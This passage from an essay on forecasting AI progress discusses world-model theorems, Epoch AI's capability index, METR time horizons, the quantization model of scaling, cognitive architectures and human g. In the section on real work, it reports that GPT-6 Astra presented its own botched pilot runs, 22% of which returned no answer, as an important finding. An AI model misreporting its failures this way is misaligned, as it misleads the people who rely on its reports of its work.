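- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
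- Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by no more than a fraction δ. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 45% of the time.

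Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For example, suppose that pushing a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and that the door then closes again. The researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks "more than 60" because that is far more likely. The researcher then repeats the choice with other numbers in place of 60. The agent switches to the "at most" goal at around 70, which gives an estimate of 70% for the lever.

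If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the example, a goal with 100 pushes has 201 subgoals, one for the first move and one for each push and each outcome. With δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. With 10,000 pushes, this limit falls to about 0.005. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if it often fails at those goals.

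Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the fourth assumption, but the estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem has limits. An agent that cares only about the next step can act perfectly without a world model, because it needs to know which action is best but not how often that action works. An agent may also know little about rare events. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

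These results support the inference Lake and colleagues drew from Frostbite. An agent that can pursue many different long-term goals in a game must have learned how the game works. But the proof holds for any design and any training method, so it doesn't imply that engineers must build the world model in as a separate module. It shows that the agent's choices contain information about how the game works, but not that the agent uses its model to plan.

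The absence of a module called "world model" is no evidence that a system will fail at long tasks. The theorem doesn't help forecasters predict success either, because it guarantees that the component is there only in agents that can already achieve long goals, and a forecaster could observe that ability directly.

The theorem is compatible with a narrower form of LeCun's view. Richens and colleagues assume a capable agent and don't specify what kind of training produces one, so LLMs may still be unable to learn enough about the physical world from text. They also think their result strengthens the case for building explicit world models, since a capable agent must learn a world model anyway and an explicit one may need less data. Success on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee that a system has a usable model. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which a language model trained on turn-by-turn taxi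 directions in New York gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour.

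## The case against short lists: one general scale, or a very large number of skills

If ordinary training can produce a world model that nobody designed, a forecaster may not need to know which components a system contains. Some researchers think a single number can track progress, because AI systems tend to get better at most things together. Others think intelligence consists of a huge number of small skills, so a component such as "reasoning" covers thousands of skills that a system may learn at different times. On either view, a list of about ten components is the wrong level of detail.

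### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern he saw across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes their program.

In chess, many researchers tried to capture how strong players think about a position, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

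Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, computing power is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. He named two such methods, search and learning.

He also argued that the contents of minds are too complex for any simple account of space, objects or other agents, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such things. If he is right, a list like the one by Lake and colleagues may describe what a successful system learns, but it is a poor guide to what engineers still have to invent.

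Marcus's objection that Sutton's examples were closed-ended is much weaker now that language models have learned to write and program through general training methods. But we can't tell from Sutton's argument which general method will keep working. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton doubted that LLMs were the right one, because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience. Forecasters also can't get dates from the argument. To predict those, they need a measure that has risen steadily enough to extrapolate.

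### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual benchmarks make poor long-term measures, because most become too easy within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to join many of them into one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

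expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The following example has two models, with capabilities of 3 and 1, and three invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty (D) | Slope (α) | Stronger model (C = 3) | Weaker model (C = 1) |
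|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 27% | 5% |
| Steep | 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

In practice, researchers know only the scores and have to work backwards from them. Suppose a third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%. Its capability must be 4, so we would expect it to score about 95% on the easy benchmark. This is how the method compares models that have no tests in common, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

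Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, to zero, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

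The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4.

More computation explains only part of this rise. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year even if developers had never increased training computation. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5, but it suggests that a forecaster can't rely only on extrapolating the growth of computing power. Sutton's argument is consistent with this, since better algorithms can be general methods too.

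### How METR measures a time horizon

A capability of 4.4 means little by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR measures it in four steps:

1. It assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from single actions that take seconds to projects that take hours.
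2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take.
3. It runs the AI model on the same tasks and records which ones it completes.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has almost the same form as the one in Epoch AI's index:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. If h is one hour and α is 1, using natural logarithms, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

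The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It also depends on which people are timed doing the tasks. METR found that its own engineers completed maintenance tasks from its code around ten times faster than the people it had hired to do them.

### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues tested whether their combined capability scores could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, reached 0.75 by itself, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath did better than the capability scores, at 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified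 did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software engineering, as most of METR's tasks do.

The fitted line converts capability into a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives a time horizon of about three hours. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress if used in September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

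An R² of 0.85 is impressive for a single number, but it partly reflects the passage of time. Newer models usually do better on both measures, so almost any two measures of AI progress will be correlated if the models span several years. Models released at around the same time are harder to tell apart.

The scale also reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability estimates were based on those same scores, so this shows that one number summarises them well, but not that it can forecast new ones. The errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Factor analyses of benchmark scores find a similar split.

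### Index scores and real work

A high score on the index doesn't mean a model can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

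Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. The points they missed were often the hardest, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing the staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission.

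*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. A forecaster can use the index to rank models, but not to tell whether the best one can do a job unaided.

A model can also be strong at some kinds of work and weak at others. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

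Epoch AI has responded to such differences by publishing separate scores for some fields. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. Small gaps in the general score deserve little weight, because the scores can change after publication. By late October, Fable 5.1's general score was 166, perhaps because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds new results.

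A single scale is therefore more useful for telling generations of models apart than for choosing between rivals of the same generation. This is a serious weakness for a company picking a model for a particular job, but it matters less for a forecast several years ahead. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by six points, while its general score is 16 points above GPT-5's, which came out about a year earlier.

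### The problem of units

To say whether AI progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Celsius is such a scale because a rise of one degree is the same increase in temperature whatever the starting point. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this interpretation has not been justified for any measure of AI capability.

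The S-shaped curve, rather than any discovery about the models, determines the size of each step on the index. If α is 1, a model that improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark gains one unit, and a model that improves from 50% to 88% gains two. Another formula would space the models differently, and the data don't show which is right, because a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the scores just as well.

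Lewis argues that minutes, though real units, are the wrong ones for capability. The 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that time horizons may be growing exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A model that improves steadily would then have a time horizon that keeps doubling. On METR's tasks, each doubling corresponds to a gain of only about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

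This affects how we should interpret the apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the annual gain in capability roughly doubled that spring, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. METR had found that the doubling time for time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four. Lewis thinks the two measures may share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration. Researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around that time, and these separated models more sharply than older ones did. METR's scale may be distorted for a similar reason, at the point where models moved from its shortest tasks to longer ones. Lewis considers this explanation far from proven. Ho and colleagues are also cautious about their method for detecting accelerations, because it found one in 38% of simulated histories that contained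 none.

The objection is strong against claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another or that progress has doubled in speed. It is much weaker against a forecast that a model will complete half of all week-long software tasks by a certain date. That forecast requires the past trend in time horizons to continue, but not that a week-long task be any particular amount harder than a day-long one. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by predicting something observable.

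### Many small skills, learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues gave the many-skills view a mathematical form in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They wanted to explain why a language model's loss (its average prediction error) falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some of its abilities appear suddenly. They proposed that a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first.

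They also assumed that a few skills are useful very often and most are useful very rarely. If k is a skill's position in order of usefulness, the share of predictions that need it is

p(k) ∝ k^−(1 + α)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The α here is a different quantity from the slope in Epoch AI's formula, and determines how quickly skills become rarer. A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of the missing skills gives

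remaining loss ∝ n^−α

This loss excludes the minimum that no amount of training can remove. When α is 1, for example, the network needs the tenth skill only a hundredth as often as the first. A network with ten skills lacks the one it needs in about 6% of cases, and one with 100 skills in about 0.6%. Each new skill lowers the average loss by a small step, and thousands of these steps look like a smooth curve.

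If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, the remaining loss is proportional to N^−α. Training data can also limit the number of skills. Suppose a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p(n) examples of skill n, so the number of skills the network can learn grows as D^(1/(1 + α)), and the remaining loss is proportional to D^(−α/(1 + α)).

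For real language models, α is much smaller than 1, typically about 0.08. At that value, halving the remaining loss would take thousands of times as many skills, too many for any forecaster to list.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with hundreds of subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, but its average loss followed the smooth curve the theory predicted.

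The evidence from language was weaker. Some predictions improved suddenly as the models got larger, and others improved gradually, perhaps because they depended on several skills. The researchers also grouped predictions that would change a model's parameters in similar ways during training. Some groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But dividing a model's predictions into groups doesn't prove that the model consists of separate skills.

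Later work has supported the mathematics more than the claim about language models. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues solved a simplified version of the theory exactly. Their equations matched how a small neural network picked up new skills, but on the same kind of artificial problem. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu, Liu and Gore, offered another possible explanation for smooth loss curves. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, but less as the network gets wider. A smooth curve alone is therefore not evidence for discrete skills.

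The original theory also treats the skills as largely independent. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) dropped that assumption in *On the creation of narrow AI*. In their artificial tasks, some skills built on others, and a network sometimes had to train on a broad range of tasks to learn a narrow one efficiently. They also found that a skill often doesn't occupy a separate part of the network that researchers could cut out. If real skills depend on one another in this way, training on one subject can help with another, and progress will look more general than it would if the skills were independent.

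Even independent skills could produce a single scale. If every developer trains on similar data, every model will learn the skills in roughly the same order. Stronger models will have all the skills of weaker ones and more, so they will score higher on nearly every benchmark, even without a general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related argument about human test scores. While models learn skills in roughly the same order, one number can describe how far each has progressed, but that number becomes less reliable when developers start buying different data.

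### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of these abilities.

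There is some evidence for both a deep world and a contingent one. Early LLMs trained on general web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as we would expect in a deep world. AlphaGo, by contrast, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. More recently, Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models became excellent at coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This spending suggests a contingent world, though Epoch AI points out that training on one industry's tasks might still generalise well to others.

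The distinction matters most for tasks on which developers have not yet tried to improve performance. In a deep world, a forecaster can extrapolate the general scale and expect performance on these tasks to improve with the rest. In a contingent world, the forecaster should find out where developers are spending money on training data. For example, Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their benchmark to concentrate on the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. If developers share these priorities, a contingent world implies slower progress in the fields they neglect.

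The two worlds would also differ if investment fell. In a contingent world, progress depends on developers continuing to pay for improvements in every field, so cuts to specialised training data would slow progress in the fields that lost it. Such cuts would matter less in a deep world, although developers would still need to pay for computing power and research. While investment keeps growing, the same straight line could appear in both worlds, so a good record of extrapolation is weak evidence that a single ability produces the trend.

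Neither approach helps much with an ability that nobody measures. GPT-5 was far above GPT-4 on the general scale, yet both scored zero for long-term memory storage under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Scores on a scale built from single-session benchmarks can keep rising without any progress on long-term memory. One advantage of a short list is that it can draw attention to an ability that the available benchmarks leave out.

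Epoch AI suggests testing the deep view with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data. Scores that still followed the general scale would support the deep view. But researchers outside the companies don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

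## What cognitive architectures showed about building from a list

Researchers have been trying to build minds from short lists of parts since the 1950s. The resulting programs, called cognitive architectures, show how far people got by starting with a list and combining its parts.

### From one method to a whole mind

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created the General Problem Solver, a program meant to work on any problem that someone could state formally. It used means-ends analysis, which meant comparing the current situation with the goal and looking for an action that would reduce the difference. If the program couldn't take that action yet, it set a subgoal of making the action possible. This worked on logic proofs and small puzzles, but larger problems had far too many sequences of actions to search.

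Newell also worried that psychologists were studying the mind one effect at a time. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) lists 59 such effects and 24 either-or questions that psychologists hoped to settle, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. Newell admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would produce a theory.

Part of Newell's diagnosis applies to component lists too. A programming language has basic operations, such as addition, and a control structure, which determines which operation comes next. Someone who has only the list of operations can't tell which sequences of them are possible. Newell complained that a leading model of human memory had no control structure, so its users had to invent a separate one for each task.

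Allen Newell suggested three remedies: building complete simulations, studying all aspects of one complex task such as chess, or writing a single program to perform many different experimental tasks. That program might even take a whole intelligence test. In a 1990 book he called for unified theories, in which one set of assumptions would account for all of cognition.

A cognitive architecture is an attempt at such a theory. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird define it in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition* as the fixed structure in which the mind's processing takes place. Two became especially influential, Soar and ACT-R. Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed Soar, and John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom later continued the work at other universities (*Score*, 2023). John Anderson developed ACT-R, also at Carnegie Mellon.

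### One decision in Soar

*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a water jug puzzle to illustrate how Soar makes decisions. Suppose there is a tap, a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, both empty, and the goal is to get exactly one litre into the smaller jug. In the terms of *CogRec* (2025), Soar's cycle has five phases:

1. **Input.** The perception module puts the contents of both jugs into working memory, which already holds the goal.
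2. **Propose.** Procedural memory holds if-then rules, and Soar checks their conditions against working memory. The rule "if a jug is not full, propose filling it" matches both jugs, so there are two candidate actions. If Soar needs a fact that is missing, such as the size of a jug, a rule can put a cue into working memory, and declarative memory returns the fact.
3. **Select.** Soar looks for rules that favour one candidate over the other. Here it has none, which creates an impasse. Soar makes choosing between the jugs a subgoal and runs the same cycle on that, trying out each action on an internal copy of the puzzle. Filling the small jug leads to the goal in four moves: fill it, empty it into the large jug, fill it again, and top up the large jug. Starting with the large jug takes at least six.
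4. **Apply.** Soar carries out the selected action, which changes working memory.
5. **Output.** The motor module turns on the tap, and the next cycle begins.

Soar can then save the subgoal's result as a new rule that favours the small jug in this situation, so the same impasse won't occur again. This is called chunking. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens it to a program updating its own source code.

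ACT-R has broadly the same modules. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes a design that the two architectures share, in which learning can change the contents of the modules but not the modules themselves or the connections between them.

Those modules contain nothing about jugs, so a programmer has to supply the rules for filling, emptying and pouring. A puzzle about train timetables would need different rules. An architecture provides only the fixed machinery of the mind, and Newell had written that predicting what a person will do also requires knowing the person's goals and the structure of the task.

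### What 84 architectures could do

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) is the most inclusive survey of the field. It estimates that around 300 architectures existed and examines 84, of which 49 were still active.

| Component | How many of the 84 had it |
|---|---|
| Working memory | All, in some form |
| Long-term memory for facts or skills | Almost all |
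| Any kind of learning | 65 |
| Vision | Slightly more than half, often only simulated |
| Reinforcement learning | Nearly half |
| Metacognition | About a third |
| Creativity | 7 |

Memory for particular past experiences was also comparatively neglected, and very few architectures could reason about what another person believes.

The agreement at the top of the table is weaker than it looks, because Kotseruba and Tsotsos partly selected for it by generally choosing systems that had mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning. The same name can also refer to quite different mechanisms, as with working memory. In ACT-R, each stored item has an activation level that changes with use, and the most active items are most likely to enter working memory. ARCADIA's working memory holds three to six objects, while MDB's holds up to 20 items. EPIC drops unused items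 after four to nine seconds.

The survey found more than 900 projects that used these architectures. Over a third replicated psychology experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. A few did practical work on a large scale. Soar controlled simulated pilots in military exercises, and an architecture called RCS ran an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service. Most demonstrations were much narrower, such as a system that could discuss the colours and shapes of objects on a table.

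None of the 84 architectures came close to demonstrating all the abilities the survey covered, although the average project was about 15 years old. Most couldn't build on one task when they moved to the next, because researchers used different models, settings or knowledge for each. SPA was a rare exception that could perform eight unrelated tasks without such changes. An architecture could therefore be credited with a wide range of abilities even though no single program had them all.

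### The Common Model and the brain

In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a developer of ACT-R, drew up a list that they thought the field could agree on. They based it on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture by Rosenbloom. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, and it is now called the Common Model of Cognition.

The Common Model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and declarative long-term memory. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) explains that they connect through working memory. Procedural memory can read and change everything in working memory, while declarative memory can use only a small section reserved for cues and retrieved facts. The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how its parts work, so it supplies some of the control structure that Newell had found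 missing.

Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned whether convergence between architectures was good enough evidence for the model. Soar and ACT-R came from the same university, and Rosenbloom had helped build Soar before he built Sigma, so agreement among the three architectures is much weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

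Andrea Stocco and colleagues looked for independent evidence in a 2021 study of brain scans, which covered 200 people according to *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021). Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the method and apply it to new data. It assigns one group of brain areas to each component and models their activity with the equation

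dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five groups and dy/dt is how fast it changes. The inputs, x, are events such as a picture appearing on a screen, and C gives the effect of each input on each group. A gives the strength of the connections between the groups. Each theory of how the mind is organised allows some connections in A and rules out others. The researchers estimate the strengths of the allowed connections, then compare how well each theory fits the recorded activity.

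Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives. In three, all communication went through a single hub, which was working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory. In the other three, signals passed in stages from perception to action, and the models differed in where procedural memory came in the sequence. They found that the Common Model fitted better than the alternatives across tasks that included language, mathematics and social reasoning.

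Sibert and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 168 people who lay in the scanner without a task, and the data again favoured the Common Model. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over another, exceeded 10^250 against every rival. Values above 150 count as very strong evidence.

This number shows only that the Common Model was the best of the seven. All seven had the same five components and differed only in their connections, so the test could not show whether these were the right components. For example, it didn't include a model with a separate attention module, or one that split long-term memory in two. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that the models left out large parts of the brain, including networks involved in attention, and that the perception component covered only vision. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods*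 argues that researchers will need different methods to test more complex versions of the Common Model.

### How the list would have misled a forecaster

A forecaster who used the architects' list as a checklist for general intelligence in 2016 would have judged Soar much closer to the goal than any neural network. Soar already had a working memory, long-term memories for skills, facts and experiences, and a way of learning new rules.

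The large gains in general ability came instead from language models, which have no purpose-built modules for facts, skills and planning. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which proposes a new cognitive architecture, says such architectures were a fairly major part of AI before the shift to large neural networks. This history fits Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation overtake hand-built designs. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* even uses a language model, trained on data from psychology experiments, to take up Newell's 1990 call for a unified theory.

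Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, who built cognitive architectures, underestimated language models. In *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research* (2022), they described AI systems that produced fluent text as specialised systems for narrowly defined tasks, and wrote that these could give "the false impression of a mind at work". Eight months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned points for general knowledge, literacy and mathematics under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its tasks were no longer narrow, though this doesn't settle whether it has a mind.

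Soar also shows why it isn't enough to note that a component is present. Patel regards continual learning as the main obstacle to AGI, yet Soar has been able to learn lasting new rules since the 1980s, through chunking. Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos say makes a system more efficient at solving similar problems but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. It can also create so many rules that the system slows down. To be useful for forecasting, a list would have to state how well each component must work.

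The comparison between architectures and language models isn't a controlled experiment. Most architectures came from academic groups with far less data and computing power than leading language models use, so we can't tell how a modular system would have done with the same resources. Language models may also have acquired some of the functions on the list through training, since their parameters store both facts and skills. This history is strong evidence that having the list was not enough to build general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that the components on it are unnecessary.

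### The architects' reply

The Common Model's developers can reply that it describes human cognition and was never meant to predict when AI would gain particular abilities. It records what researchers agree a humanlike mind must contain, and its developers have been open about the gaps. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls it "radically incomplete" and proposes two more modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment. USC's *2017 Symposium* page explains that items are often missing because researchers haven't reached a consensus on them, not because they are unimportant.

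This defends the Common Model well as psychology, but it fits the wider field less well. Kotseruba and Tsotsos include Soar and ACT-R among the few architectures explicitly aimed at AGI. Their builders hoped that a correct account of the human mind would also lead to a machine with general intelligence.

The defence also makes the list less useful to forecasters, because accepting it means accepting that the list is incomplete and that a machine unlike a human mind may not need everything on it. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) raised a related problem when it compared the proposal with the Standard Model of particle physics, which has symmetry laws that make it predictive. A model of the mind has no obvious equivalent to those laws. Researchers also had not agreed how detailed a list of the mind's elements should be.

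### The list returns in language agents

Language models gave the architects' list a new use, as a plan for the scaffold. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* proposed a framework known as CoALA, with three main parts:

- Memory consists of working memory and separate long-term stores for experiences, facts and skills.
- Actions can be internal, such as reasoning or retrieving a memory, or external, such as using a tool.
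- A decision process chooses what to do next. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as proposing, evaluating and selecting actions.

On the jug puzzle, the agent's working memory would contain a description of the jugs and the goal. The language model would suggest moves, assess them and choose one, and the scaffold would carry it out and add the result to working memory. Nobody would have to write a rule about filling jugs, because the model has learned about jugs and water from its training text. The modules would organise the work, but training would supply most of the knowledge that Soar's programmers had to supply by hand.

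CoALA leaves out parts of the older architectures. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA relies mainly on prompts and the model's responses instead of ACT-R's activation formulas, and doesn't prescribe a formal chunking mechanism. An agent can save what it has learned, but its designer has to decide what to save and how. LeCun's six-module design differs more sharply from the older architectures, because training would shape most of its modules.

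Researchers also use language models to improve the old architectures. *CogRec* describes a recommendation system in which Soar consults a language model when it reaches an impasse. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines how well language models translate models written for the two architectures. All this work aims to reduce hand programming. The architects are interested too. The University of Michigan's list of Soar publications includes a 2024 report by Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom, Stocco and David Reitter on a symposium about combining architectures with generative models.

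*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference for designing agents' memory, but argues that it names different kinds of long-term memory without giving them different rules for updating and forgetting. For example, an agent should keep a research finding until better evidence replaces it, but its memory of a user's correction yesterday should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit.

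A list based on computers instead of minds shows a different gap in agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a survey by Mi and colleagues that compares an agent's context window to main memory and its databases to a disk. On this comparison, agents lack a cache, the small, fast store for data a computer needs often. Neither list shows how much an agent would gain from adding the missing part, though researchers can estimate the value of existing modules by removing them and measuring the change in performance.

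## What the general factor in human test scores does and does not show

The builders of Soar and ACT-R chose components they thought a working mind would need. Psychologists who study intelligence got their lists by giving many people many tests and looking for patterns in the scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities, came out of this work.

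### From Spearman to three levels

Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) compared how well village schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, shades and weights with three people's ratings of their intelligence, one for cleverness at school and two for common sense. Three senses and three raters gave nine correlations. If the senses had nothing to do with intelligence, about half of these should have been negative. All nine were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

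Errors in measurement usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so Spearman corrected for them. One formula raised the average to 0.60 and another to 0.54, and he used the lower figure.

Later researchers found that scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. The general factor, or human g, is the single factor that accounts for the largest share of the differences in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this share is typically 40% to 60%.

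The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought a single factor hid too much. In the 1930s he developed a way to extract several factors at once and described intelligence as seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

A model with a general factor and a model with only separate, correlated abilities can fit the same scores. Suppose two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. A general factor that affects all four tests, plus a verbal factor and a spatial factor, can reproduce these correlations exactly. A verbal factor and a spatial factor alone can also reproduce them exactly if the two factors correlate at 0.5. Thurstone later accepted that his primary abilities were correlated, which allowed for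 a general factor that influences them all.

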